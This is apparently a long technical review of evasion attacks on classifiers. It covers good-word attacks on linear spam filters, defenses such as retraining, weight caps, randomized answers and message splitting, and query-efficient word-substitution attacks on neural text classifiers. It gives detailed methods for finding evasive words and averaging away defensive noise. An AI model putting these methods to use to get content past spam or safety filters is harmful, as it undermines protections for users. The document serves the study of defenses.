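Without feedback, naive Bayes was easier to evade than maximum entropy, taking 112 words from the best list compared with 149. With feedback, maximum entropy was easier to evade. First-N needed only 20 words against it, while Best-N, which takes many more queries, needed 29 against naive Bayes. Yet the maximum entropy filter was more accurate on ordinary mail.

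The filters' weights explain this result. The two filters had similar negative weights on average, but the maximum entropy filter's weights had heavier tails, meaning that more of them were far from zero.

Suppose two small filters each have ten good words with an average weight of −0.1. In one, all ten weights are −0.1. In the other, nine are −0.03 and the tenth is −0.73. An attacker who picks a word at random lowers the score by 0.1 on average with either filter. An attacker who can find the best word lowers it by 0.1 in the first filter and 0.73 in the second.

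Best-N deliberately looks for the strongest words, but First-N also favors them, because a word has to close the gap to get on the list. If the gap is 0.05, a word at −0.73 gets on the list but one at −0.03 does not. Heavier tails can also widen the gap, since the word that separates the witness pair may have a large weight. The attacker then has to test more words, but those that succeed are stronger. This may be why First-N took more queries against maximum entropy than against naive Bayes and still produced a better list.

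Accuracy on ordinary mail is therefore a poor guide to how well a filter resists good words. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes a 2014 experiment that tested this with two other linear filters, a support vector machine and logistic regression. They were equally accurate on unmodified mail, but logistic regression held up better when an attacker who knew the weights, and so needed no queries, added the most effective good words.

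### When more queries are worth it

The first few thousand queries save far more words than the rest. Against maximum entropy, First-N reduces the number of words from 149 to 20 with 4,262 queries, or about 33 queries per word saved. Best-N saves another 11 words but takes 64,725 more queries, or about 5,900 per word. Against naive Bayes, the number of queries per word rises less steeply, from about 58 to about 1,960.

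The benefit of First-N also depends on how well the attacker could have guessed without queries. Against maximum entropy, the Reuters list was the worst of the four frequency ratio lists, and First-N would save 715 words compared with it, using only six queries for each word saved. Queries therefore help most when the attacker doesn't know what kind of filter they are facing.

Whether saving 11 words justifies sending tens of thousands of test messages depends on how much spam the attacker plans to send. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 queries reasonable if the resulting list gets 10 million emails past the filter, since that is one test message for every 100 emails. But if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, they think even 10,000 queries might be too many.

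Against a maximum entropy filter, the test messages for Best-N would add about 0.7% to a mailing of 10 million, and those for First-N about 0.04%. If the filter protects 1,000 accounts, Best-N takes 69 test messages per account and First-N takes more than four. Graham-Cumming's attack took 10,000 for one account. These comparisons count every query equally, although a blocked test message may put the attacker's account at risk.

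A test message can also take more work than an ordinary spam message, because the attacker has to check what happened to it. Lowd and Meek acknowledge this but point out that much of the work can run in parallel. In First-N, for instance, the result for "meeting" doesn't affect how the attacker tests "thursday", so both messages can go out at the same time. In Best-N, the attacker has to wait for each round of ranking to finish, because it determines which words remain. Running tests in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the number of queries.

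### Getting a single message through

First-N and Best-N produce word lists that a spammer can use in many messages. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek tested their ACRE algorithm for yes-or-no features on the same two filters. This algorithm is meant instead to get one particular message delivered with as few changes as possible.

Words that get one message delivered may not work for another. In the seven-word filter, adding "meeting thursday" is enough to get "refinance offer" delivered. If the message also includes "click", it scores 1.5, and the same two words lower the score only to 0.2. The filter still blocks it, so the attacker has to search again. A list of good words is easier to reuse because each word has the same weight in every message, but the list doesn't show how many words a particular message needs.

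The ACRE attacker can also remove or disguise words in the sales pitch, whereas First-N and Best-N only produce words to add. Each word added or disguised counted as one change. In simulation, the attacker started each run with one legitimate email and one spam email and sent test messages to an account protected by the filter. Lowd and Meek knew the filter's weights, so they could calculate the MAC, the smallest possible number of changes, and compare it with the number the attacker made.

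They tried three word lists: the 23,000-word dictionary, the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, and 1,000 English words chosen at random from those the filter used. They ran the algorithm 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list. The table gives the median cost, the median ratio of that cost to the MAC, and the number of queries.

| Word list | Filter | Cost | Cost ÷ MAC | Median queries | Most queries |
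|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The median cost was within 17% of the optimum in every setting. The worst result in any successful run was 1.5 times the optimum, below the theoretical limit of 2.

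The short lists cut the number of queries by at least 90% and made the results only slightly worse. Against maximum entropy, an attacker with 1,000 random words needed 12 changes instead of 10. The full dictionary took 110,000 more queries to save those two changes, or 55,000 per change, which is even more than for Best-N. The random list also did about as well as the list of common words, so the attacker doesn't need to know which words are common in the filter's training mail. Lowd and Meek's conference poster described the smaller lists as almost as good and concluded that the algorithms were practical.

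Naive Bayes was harder to attack than maximum entropy, requiring more word changes and more queries. Its weights were smaller, so the attacker needed more changes to get the message delivered. The algorithm tries to undo or replace each change, so a longer list of changes takes more queries to shorten. With the full dictionary, the worst case against naive Bayes took 723 changes and nearly 6.5 million queries, compared with 49 changes and 646,000 queries against maximum entropy.

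These figures exclude the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and the 27.6% of runs against maximum entropy in which the attacker never found a witness pair. The attacker could swap words only in the body of the email, so other features sometimes decided the outcome. For example, suppose the headers of the legitimate email add −1.5 to the seven-word filter's score. If the attacker keeps those headers and replaces the whole body with "refinance offer", the message scores −0.3. The filter still delivers it, so the attacker finishes the search without seeing a blocked message.

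Lowd and Meek think an attacker could usually solve this by changing the subject line and a few other easily guessed features, or by starting from a different pair of emails, but they didn't include these remedies in the experiment. Against the maximum entropy filter, an attacker with the full dictionary got within 17% of the optimum in at least half of the runs that didn't fail, or at least 36% of all runs.

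With the full dictionary, the median ACRE run used about four times as many queries as Best-N against naive Bayes and nearly twice as many against maximum entropy, and it got only one message through. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be general and easy to analyze, not to save queries, and refer to their good word attacks for an approach that uses fewer. Unlike Best-N, ACRE does guarantee a limit on the number of word changes in an individual message.

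## Experiments and analysis of defences

A list of good words helps a spammer only while the filter gives those words negative weights. Lowd and Meek considered several defenses and found only frequent retraining effective. They rejected looking for strings of unrelated words, because a spammer can hide good words in plausible text, for example by searching the web for paragraphs that contain many of them.

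### Retraining on attacked messages

Suppose "meeting" occurs in 10% of legitimate mail and just under 5% of spam, which gives it a naive Bayes weight of about −0.8. If spammers add the word until 10% of spam contains it, and the filter trains on those messages, the weight rises to 0, and above 10% the word becomes a sign of spam.

To test retraining, Lowd and Meek randomly divided their 10,000 test messages into two halves. They padded the spam in one half with words from First-N or Best-N lists and left the legitimate mail unchanged. They then added these 5,000 messages to the original 500,000 training messages and retrained the filters. The new messages made up only 1% of the training data, so Lowd and Meek also tried including up to 100 copies of each, enough to raise their share to half. They used the other 5,000 messages to measure how much spam the retrained filters blocked. The table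 compares each result with how much unpadded spam the original filter blocked.

| Filter | Word list | Padded spam, original filter | Padded spam, retrained filter | Ordinary spam, retrained filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | First-N | −62.5% | +0.02% | +0.02% |
| | Best-N | −87.2% | +1.4% | +1.4% |
| Maximum entropy | First-N | −99.8% | +0.3% | +0.6% |
| | Best-N | −99.9% | −0.15% | +0.9% |

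Retraining undid almost all of the damage. The small gains on ordinary spam may have occurred because the added messages arrived in the same week as the test mail. Lowd and Meek also chose the number of copies that worked best on test data, which could make the results look slightly better than they would be in use.

The padding in both halves came from the same lists, which the attacker had compiled by probing the original filter, and nobody probed the retrained one. The experiment therefore shows that an old list stops working, but an attacker could run First-N again to look for words that the new filter still trusts. First-N took fewer than 5,000 queries on average against the original filters. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that the outcome depends on who adapts faster, and "assume (and hope!)" that it is the defender. The defender also needs correct labels for the padded spam, which are hard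 to collect quickly if the filter is delivering that spam as legitimate mail.

Jorgensen and colleagues found the same effect with other filters. When they added ten good words to half of the training spam, logistic regression caught about a third more spam in the most heavily padded test set. When they added 30 or more, good words in the test spam began to make it easier to detect. They caution that this works only if spammers keep using the words the filter has trained on. They drew the good words for both the training and test spam from the same list of 1,000.

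### Smaller and more even weights

A defender can also try to make good words less valuable before an attack. Lowd and Meek trained their maximum entropy filter with a penalty of λ²/(2σ²) on each weight λ, where σ² is the prior variance. They reduced σ² from 0.1 to 0.01, which raised the penalty for a weight of 1 from 5 to 50. Because the penalty depends on the square of the weight, two weights of −0.3 together receive half the penalty of one weight of −0.6, which favors spreading evidence across words.

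Each attack needed 60% to 100% more words against the new filter and at most three times as many queries. For Best-N, that means roughly 14 to 18 words instead of 9. Naive Bayes was still harder to evade, at 29 words. Lowd and Meek thought a smaller variance might help further but would make the filter less accurate on ordinary mail.

Limiting negative weights makes the seven-word filter less accurate because some legitimate emails need those weights to pass. Suppose the defender allows no weight below −0.3, which raises the weights of "meeting" and "thursday". All four good words together now lower a score by only 0.9, so no padding can get "refinance offer" past the filter. But a colleague's email containing "offer", "click" and "meeting" used to score −0.2 and now scores 0.3, so the filter blocks it.

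If the defender also caps positive weights at 0.3, "refinance offer" scores only 0.6, and adding "meeting thursday" gets it delivered again. If the gap is G and no good word has a weight below −c, the attacker must add at least G/c words. Halving every weight in the filter doesn't help, because it halves both G and c and leaves their ratio the same.

Later work developed this approach mainly for malware. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) modified Drebin, a linear detector of malicious Android apps, by penalizing its largest weight. This produced more even weights and better security than earlier heuristic methods. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) describes the resulting classifier, Sec-SVM, as a support vector machine with lower and upper limits on each weight. Attackers could fool the original Drebin by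 adding a negligible number of features.

According to *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017), penalizing the largest weight is, in theory, the optimal penalty against an attacker who tries to change as few features as possible. But it spreads the evidence, so fewer weights are zero and the classifier has to use more features. The paper proposes mixing this penalty with one that favors zero weights, so the defender can balance robustness against using fewer features.

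Evenly spread weights don't guarantee security, however. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) compares the evenness of 200 linear classifiers' weights with the number of changes an attacker needed, and concludes that evenness may not be a suitable measure of security. One possible reason is that evenness leaves out the gap, as in the example with both caps. The paper reports more success from choosing a spam filter's features partly by how many words an attacker would have to change.

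### Random errors

Active attacks depend on the filter's answers, so a defender might make some of those answers wrong. Suppose the filter gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, independently for each query. An attacker can send the same message several times and take the majority answer, which is wrong 10.4% of the time if the attacker sends it 3 times, 1.2% if 11 times, and 0.1% if 21 times.

The attacker can save queries by repeating only the tests that got the message delivered. Suppose First-N tests 1,000 words, of which 100 would get the test message delivered if the filter made no errors. One test of each word produces about 80 correct deliveries and 180 false ones. Testing each of those 260 words another 11 times leaves about 79 good words and two mistakes. The total is 3,860 queries, compared with 11,000 for testing every word 11 times.

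These errors harm the defender more than the attacker. A filter with a 20% error rate blocks a fifth of legitimate mail and delivers a fifth of even the most blatant spam. A lower error rate does less harm, but the attacker can average the errors away more easily. At 5%, the majority of three answers is wrong only 0.7% of the time.

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, proved that repetition defeats any error rate ρ below one half. If an attack needs q queries without errors, it needs at most

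8/(1−2ρ)² × q × ln(q/δ)

queries with them, where δ sets the accepted risk of failure. The first factor is about 22 for an error rate of 20% and 200 for one of 40%. Attacks designed for noisy answers can do better. In an experiment with 64 continuous features, copying a linear classifier took 900 queries without errors and 36,546 with a 40% error rate, using a different algorithm. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query, the cost rose from $0.09 to $3.65.

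Averaging also works on noisy scores. In *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) start with the n+1 queries needed to solve for n weights and a constant. They repeat each query, doubling the number of repeats until they know the true score precisely enough, and then solve the equations. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of repeats, so halving it takes four times as many queries.

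A more recent result appears to contradict this. *CREDIT* (2026), which adds random noise to the outputs of neural networks, calls averaging attacks inefficient and economically impractical. Its experiment kept the total number of queries fixed, so sending each query ten times left only a tenth as many different ones. The attacker's surrogate model became far less accurate as the repeats increased. But a surrogate for a neural network needs many varied examples, while n+1 are enough to copy a linear filter if the attacker can see its scores. Repetition is therefore much more practical against a linear filter, provided the attacker can send extra queries.

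### Errors only near the threshold

A defender can do less harm to ordinary mail by giving random answers only to messages close to the threshold, where the attacks described so far concentrate their queries. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) describes a defense of this kind, the boundary differentially private layer. The layer's designers tested it on models including logistic regression, at a setting that flipped the answer 48% of the time inside a zone around the boundary.

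At that rate, an attacker would need about 1,700 repeats to learn with 95% confidence which side of the threshold a message is on. But six repeats have a 97% chance of producing both answers, and seeing both proves that the message is inside the zone. Lowd and Meek warned in 2005 that an attacker could use such noise to learn how close a message is to the threshold.

Random answers near the threshold can even reveal good words that an attacker couldn't find by the same test on a reliable filter. Suppose the seven-word filter answers at random whenever a score is within 0.35 of the threshold. "Refinance offer meeting" scores 0.4, so the filter always blocks it. Adding "thanks" lowers the score to 0.3, and the answers start to vary, which tells the attacker that "thanks" is a good word. Without the noise, the filter would have blocked both messages and the attacker would have learned nothing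 from the comparison.

The noise does make reliable delivery harder. "Refinance offer meeting thursday" scores −0.1, now inside the zone, so about half of the copies are blocked. To get every copy delivered, the attacker must add all four good words, which lowers the score to −0.4. Legitimate messages inside the zone are also blocked at random.

Yan and colleagues report that their attack also defeats the boundary layer. They add that in experiments by the layer's own designers, attackers could extract close to 90% of the model with many queries. The survey *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) cites another attack that the layer can't stop unless it stores its answers and reuses them when queries are repeated.

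### Errors fixed for each message

If a filter always gives the same answer to the same message, repeating the message reveals nothing new. An attacker can avoid this limit by changing the message in a way that doesn't affect its score. In the seven-word filter, "offer today" and "offer green" both score 0.3, the same as "offer" alone. If the filter chooses its errors separately for each wording, 11 such variants reveal as much as 11 repeats would if it chose a new error each time. The defender could make the error depend only on words with nonzero weights, but the attacker could then vary the message with very weak words, though the results would be less precise.

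Fixed errors can also help a spammer directly. If the filter wrongly delivers 20% of blatant spam messages, an attacker who tries ten wordings has an 89% chance of finding one that gets through. Every copy of that message will then reach every mailbox whose filter makes the same errors.

Independent errors are more dangerous when the attacker needs only one success, as in a phishing attack on one person. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls the advantage of repeated attempts the "Nag Factor". If each attempt has a 10% chance of fooling the classifier, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. The experiment used an image classifier that took a majority vote over randomly altered copies of each picture. As the attacker kept submitting the same picture, the classifier became less robust than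 a version that always used the same alterations.

Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible, but their attacker resubmitted identical inputs, whereas a spammer can easily change the wording. They also tested attackers who knew the whole defense. Removing the randomness made little difference for two of three image defenses. For the third, it lowered accuracy under attack from 88% to 67%, although alternating between only two fixed noise patterns brought accuracy back up to 83%.

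### Choosing a classifier at random

A defender can keep several classifiers and choose one at random for each message, instead of flipping answers at a constant rate. The classifiers disagree mostly on doubtful messages, so this does less damage to ordinary mail.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a defense by Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2014) that draws a new linear classifier for every query. Attacks that searched near the boundary failed because about half the answers there were wrong, so a majority vote couldn't correct them. A simpler attack succeeded by sending random points, adding up those with one label and subtracting those with the other. The direction of the total approximates the average classifier's weights because the random errors largely cancel.

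This simpler method needed up to 10,000 queries to get within about 6 degrees of the true direction, and about 10 million to get a hundred times closer. The defense therefore greatly increased the number of queries needed for an accurate copy, but a rough copy was still practical. These experiments used continuous features. The number of queries grows at least in proportion to the number of features, so copying a filter with a large vocabulary would take many more.

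Vorobeychik and Li asked how often a defender should use each of two classifiers. In their model, the defender uses one with probability p and the other with probability 1−p, and the two disagree on a share Δ of messages. The attacker sees an unlimited number of labeled messages, knows which types of classifier the defender might use, and fits the single classifier that best matches the labels. The fitted classifier is wrong on a share Δ × min(p, 1−p) of messages. If the defender's classifiers disagree on 8% of messages, the error is 4% when the defender uses each half the time, and 0.8% when the defender uses one of them 90% of the time.

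The best choice of p depends on the attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker crafts one message to evade the imitated classifier. The attack always succeeds if the defender uses that classifier, and succeeds with probability 1−Δ if the defender uses the other. The defender does best by choosing each with probability one half, even if one is more accurate. The attack then succeeds with probability 1−Δ/2, or 96% in the example, compared with 100% against a single classifier.

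That is a small benefit, and it shrinks as the classifiers improve, because two accurate classifiers must agree on most messages. In tests on Enron email, Vorobeychik and Li gave each of two classifiers half of the features. Switching randomly between them made imitation harder, but the advantage faded as the classifiers received more training data. The model may understate the benefit because it measures disagreement on ordinary messages. A spammer picks words to fool one particular classifier, so the other could be more likely to catch the message.

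For indiscriminate attacks, which affect many messages at once, the defender usually does best using only the more accurate classifier. Vorobeychik and Li consider spam closer to this case, and phishing aimed at particular people closer to a targeted attack. Their analysis therefore offers little reason to randomize an ordinary spam filter.

The attacker in this model fits only one classifier, but an attacker who can make queries could do better. If repeated copies of a message get different answers, the two classifiers must disagree about it. If every copy gets through, both probably deliver it. The attacker can therefore search for messages that evade both, which is the same problem as evading a system that blocks whatever either filter flags. That problem can be very hard with yes-or-no features, so randomizing may still raise the number of queries needed. But a bulk spammer may not need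 to solve it if a message that evades one classifier gets half its copies delivered.

Work on image classifiers and other neural networks has been more favorable to randomizing. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) cites results from 2020 and 2021 showing that randomized classifiers have better worst-case guarantees than fixed ones. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives an exact condition for when a random mixture of two classifiers can beat both. If an attacker can fool one on 30% of inputs and the other on 40%, the mixture can beat both only if, on more than 10% of inputs, the attacker can fool each classifier, but not both with the same change. Mixing is therefore less likely to help if one classifier is much weaker. These guarantees concern the chance that a given attack succeeds, while Lucas and colleagues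 count success over repeated attempts.

In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) train many classifiers on different subsets of features and use a random selection of the classifiers to answer each query. They favor features that matter for accuracy but can change slightly at random without affecting it much. In tests on synthetic data, they report significantly better robustness, measured in queries, with little loss of accuracy.

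The assumed attacker uses multi-line search, which Nelson and colleagues designed for a filter that answers consistently. A single random answer can make the search discard the right direction or settle on the wrong cost. Some of the extra queries may therefore arise because the attack cannot handle noise, and an attacker who repeats queries might need fewer. The attacker also measures cost by straight-line distance, which multi-line search handles poorly.

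### Judging a message in parts

Good words get spam past a linear filter because they cancel out bad ones. Jorgensen and colleagues tried to prevent this with multiple-instance learning, splitting each email into parts and treating it as spam if any part looked like spam. If the seven-word filter scored "refinance offer" and "meeting thursday" separately, the first part would still get 1.2, and the filter would block the whole message.

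The filter has to find the right split without knowing which words the spammer added. The simplest method, split-half, cuts the email in the middle. Split-term sorts the words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate-looking groups, according to how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate training mail. Two other methods compare the whole message with an average spam message and an average legitimate one. A form of logistic regression, fitted during training, then estimates the probability that each part is legitimate. The filter multiplies these probabilities to get the probability that the whole email is legitimate, so one suspicious part is enough to make the result low.

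Jorgensen and colleagues tested the filters on 36,674 emails, sorted by date into 11 batches. Each filter used 500 features, and was trained on one batch and tested on the next. They added up to 500 good words to half of the test spam. They adjusted each filter so that 90% of the messages it flagged were spam, and measured its recall, the share of all spam that it caught.

| Filter | Recall without padding | Recall with 500 words added |
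|---|---|---|
| Split-term | 0.963 | 0.927 |
| Split-half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Support vector machine | 0.984 | 0.531 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |

Only half of the spam contained added words, so these averages understate the damage. If the filters caught the unpadded half as well as before, logistic regression caught about 15% of the padded spam and split-term caught about 89%. When there was no attack, however, split-term missed 3.7% of ordinary spam, compared with 1.4% for logistic regression.

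A simpler defense is to ignore good words altogether. Jorgensen and colleagues tried this by training logistic regression only on spam-like words. Padding then had no effect, but the filter never caught more than 72.3% of spam, because it had discarded useful evidence about ordinary mail.

Zhou, Jorgensen and Inge warn in *Countering Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* that the splitting method can create a loophole, because a spammer can defeat split-half by spreading good words through the whole message. When the researchers inserted three good words before and after every six words of the original text, recall fell to 0.506, compared with 0.673 when they put all the added words at the end. Split-term ignores word order, so moving the words did not affect it.

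Split-term was less successful against an attacker who knew the training data and the selected features. Jorgensen and colleagues added every good word the filter used to all the test spam. Recall fell to 0.743 for split-term and 0.057 for logistic regression. The researchers considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes. In the main test, only about 10% of the added words were among the filter's features. An attacker who used queries to find the right words would fall between these two cases, but the experiments did not test one.

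Someone probing split-term could also target bad words instead of looking for good ones. The search for a witness pair can reveal words that get a message blocked, and the attacker can then disguise or replace them. If none are left, the filter has no spam-like part to detect. In a 2025 test on neural filters that didn't use splitting, Hotoğlu and colleagues replaced the most spam-like words with a marker for unknown words, which cut one filter's accuracy from 98.6% to 55.4%. Replacing words with synonyms lowered it only to 96.3%, partly because many of the chosen words had no synonym.

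## Experiments that count queries against neural classifiers

A linear classifier gives each word one weight, so what an attacker learns about a word from one message holds for every other message. A neural classifier has no such weight, because a word's effect depends on the words around it. Suppose a movie-review classifier rates "not bad" as 80% likely to be positive and "bad" as 5%. Deleting "not" lowers the probability by 75 percentage points. If the same classifier rates "not good" at 10% and "good" at 95%, deleting "not" raises the probability by 85 points.

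An attacker with score feedback can still measure how much a word matters in a particular text by deleting it and seeing how far the probability of the original label falls. Researchers have mostly tested this on classifiers of reviews and news articles, not on spam filters, but it works the same way on any text classifier that reports probabilities.

### Deleting words and halving the text

Attackers usually estimate each word's influence by deleting the words one at a time, which takes one query per word. They then replace the most influential word with a synonym, testing one synonym per query, and move on to the next most influential word until the label changes. The estimates apply only to the original text, because replacing one word can change the influence of the others.

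Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, tried to reduce the number of queries by repeatedly halving the text. The attacker deletes the first half, restores it and deletes the second half, then continues with the half whose deletion lowered the probability more. Each split takes two queries, so finding one word among n takes about 2 × log₂(n) queries. For a 215-word review, the average length in a collection from the film site IMDB, that is about 16 queries instead of 215. The attacker reuses earlier results to find the next word. In a test on 1,000 IMDB reviews, finding ten influential words took 57 queries on average, compared with 231 for one-by-one deletion.

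Halving often misses the most influential words, and this can happen even with a linear classifier. Suppose the seven-word filter reports its scores and the attacker submits "refinance meeting offer click", which scores 0.7. Deleting "refinance meeting" lowers the score by only 0.1, because the two weights nearly cancel, while deleting "offer click" lowers it by 0.6. The attacker continues with "offer click" and finds two words with weights of 0.3 each, but never tests "refinance" alone, which has a weight of 0.9. In 583 of the 1,000 IMDB reviews, the ten words that halving found did not include the word that one-by-one deletion ranked first.

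Whether halving saves queries depends on how many words the attacker has to change. When Ghosh and Rusert allowed at most 15 changes per review, halving reduced the average from 305 queries to 156 against the compact language model DistilBERT. It also weakened the attack, as the classifier still labelled 58% of the reviews correctly, compared with 37% after one-by-one deletion. With no limit on changes, both attacks fooled the classifier on nearly every review, but halving took 526 queries and one-by-one deletion took 407.

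One reason is that deletion does all its searching at the start, so the attacker has a complete ranking after n queries. With halving, the attacker needs more queries to find each further word, and an attacker who explores the whole text tests every word as well as every group of words, which takes almost 2n queries. Poorer choices of words also add queries, because the attacker has to replace more words and test synonyms for each.

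Ghosh and Rusert calculated that an attacker who knew in advance how many changes each review needed could average 341 queries by halving when the number was 30 or less and deleting words one by one otherwise. A real attacker doesn't know the number. Attacks that relied on a guess based on the classifier's initial confidence took at least 419 queries, slightly more than always using deletion.

### Combining the two methods

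In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) combined splitting with deletion. Their hybrid method splits the text into parts, finds the most influential part and splits it again. Once a part is at most 10% of the original text's length, the attacker deletes its words one at a time. Another version splits the text into sentences first, which avoids cutting a phrase such as "not bad" in two.

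They tested the methods on four collections: IMDB reviews, Yelp reviews, AG News articles and single-sentence reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. The targets were six language models adapted for classification, from DistilBERT to Llama 3, though not every model was tested on every collection. Each test used 1,000 texts and set no limit on the number of words changed. The table shows the results for DistilBERT on IMDB reviews, with the number of queries averaged over successful attacks.

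| Method | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | 484 | 98% |
| One-by-one deletion | 425 | 99% |
| Hybrid, three parts per split | 392 | 98% |
| Hybrid, sentences first | 362 | 98% |

The largest reported reduction in queries, 25.82%, is relative to halving. Compared with one-by-one deletion, the older and more common method, the best hybrid used about 15% fewer queries. Halving is an easy baseline to beat because it took more queries than deletion in 21 of 22 combinations of model and collection, and the same number in the other. Halving also changed 9% of the words in these IMDB reviews, compared with 7% for deletion, which fits the explanation that halving picks weaker words.

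The number of queries saved varied a good deal between targets. Against GPT-2 on IMDB reviews, splitting by sentence reduced the average from 593 queries to 428 and raised the success rate from 90% to 98%. Against Llama 3, the same method took at least 436 queries, slightly more than the 430 that deletion took. It also took more queries than deletion against DistilBERT on AG News, where articles average only 43 words. An attacker who has to pick a method before seeing results may therefore save fewer queries than in the best cases.

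Better searching can eliminate only some of the queries. Deleting the words of an average IMDB review one by one takes about 215 queries, so roughly half of the 425 went to testing replacements. The attacker also has to start again with each new review, so attacking 1,000 reviews at 362 queries each would take 362,000 queries. With exact scores from a linear filter, however, an attacker can learn every weight using one more query than there are features.

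### Searching with labels alone

If the classifier returns only a label, deleting one word usually reveals nothing, because the label stays the same. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a pivot set, a small group of words that keeps the label from changing. To test a group, the attacker keeps its words and randomly replaces other words in the text with a marker for unknown words. If the label stays the same in at least 85% of these versions, the group counts as a pivot set. The attacker then replaces the words in the pivot set with similar ones to try to change the label.

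The attacker builds the group one word at a time. In the movie-review phrase "one great character interaction", keeping "great" preserved the label more often than keeping any other single word, but not often enough to reach the threshold. Adding "character" brought the pair above it. Testing every candidate equally would waste queries on words that clearly don't matter, so the method treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines. Each candidate group is a machine, and each query is one play. The attacker makes a few queries for every candidate, then concentrates on those whose ranking is still uncertain.

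Liang and colleagues gave each attack a budget of 100 queries and let the search for a pivot set use up to 80 of them. Before starting, the attacker tests a few randomly masked versions of the text and gives up if the label looks too stable. Against a classifier built on BERT, the attack succeeded on 47.5% of short movie reviews, which averaged 18 words, but on only 9.7% of Yelp reviews, which averaged 133. With 100 queries, the attacker can't test every word of a typical Yelp review even once. Length isn't the only factor, since the attack succeeded on 39.7% of Yahoo questions, which averaged 151 words. The classifier sorted those questions into ten topics, so a changed question could receive any of nine wrong labels.

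PivotAttack had the highest success rate in most comparisons with seven earlier attacks. Against BERT on Yelp reviews, it tied with the best of them but changed 1.0% of the words, compared with 2.1% for the other attack. The search for pivot words accounts for a modest part of its success. Against an older kind of neural network, choosing the group of words at random reduced the success rate from 50.6% to 46% on movie reviews and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp.

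The bandit method has a mathematical guarantee, but it is very weak at the settings used in these experiments. With a probability of at least 15%, the method finds a group whose rate of preserving the label is within 0.9 of the best available. Almost any group would meet that standard, since the rate can only lie between 0 and 1. The evidence for the method is therefore its measured results.

Those results are far below the success rates with score feedback. Against DistilBERT on Yelp reviews, Belde and colleagues reached 97% with an average of 319 queries, while PivotAttack reached 8.6% with 100. The hidden scores can't explain the whole difference, because the score-based attack also had no query limit and changed about 12% of the words, ten times as many as PivotAttack.

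### Finding out what a label means

Queries can also help someone who isn't trying to evade a classifier. In *Label Forensics*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) consider an investigator who finds an undocumented text classifier and wants to know what its labels, such as 0 and 1, stand for.

The investigator starts with words from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations, and has a language model write a sentence around each one. The investigator then groups these sentences by the label the classifier gives them. If a label comes up too rarely, the investigator adds paraphrases, sentences with related words and a collection of harmful text.

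The investigator then looks for sentences that are typical of each label. A separate model turns a sentence into numbers, adds random noise and converts the result back into a new sentence. The more noise it can add before the label changes, the more stable the original sentence is. The investigator finds this limit by binary search, using a batch of queries at each noise level, and keeps sentences that are stable, close to others with the same label and far from those with different labels. Finally, a language model suggests short descriptions of what the chosen sentences have in common.

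Du and colleagues tested this on classifiers for emotion, sentiment, spam, toxic language and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a language model to ignore its restrictions. On average, the classifiers assigned the intended label to 92.24% of new sentences generated from the investigator's understanding of that label. The spam classifier did so for 96.0%.

That measures how reliably the sentences get the label, which is easier than describing what the label means. For the emotion classifier, the descriptions were nearly exact matches, such as "joy" and "anger". For the spam classifier, they were "irrationality, trustlessness" for spam and "brightness, cleanliness" for legitimate mail, and few people would guess from these that it was a spam filter.

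Du and colleagues tested an undocumented classifier from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They concluded that it detected sentiment, because sentences with label 0 were mostly critical and those with label 1 were mostly favorable. As a check, they compared its labels with those of the five known classifiers. Label 0 was most similar to "very negative", with a score of 0.36, but the spam classifier's label for legitimate mail scored nearly as high, at 0.31. The example sentences are therefore better evidence than the similarity scores.

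### Why some queries cost more

All the experiments so far count every query equally. In practice, a query that the classifier flags as bad can harm the attacker much more than one it accepts. An email provider has no reason to react when its spam filter delivers a test message, but repeated blocked messages may lead it to investigate or suspend the account that sent them.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, express the cost of an attack as

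cost = all queries × base cost + flagged queries × extra cost of being flagged

To compare the harm to an attacker from flagged and accepted queries, the researchers looked at the rules of social networks. Facebook restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let users upload 1,000 photos to an album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. From such limits, they estimated that a flagged query is about 1,000 to 10,000 times as bad for an attacker as an accepted one.

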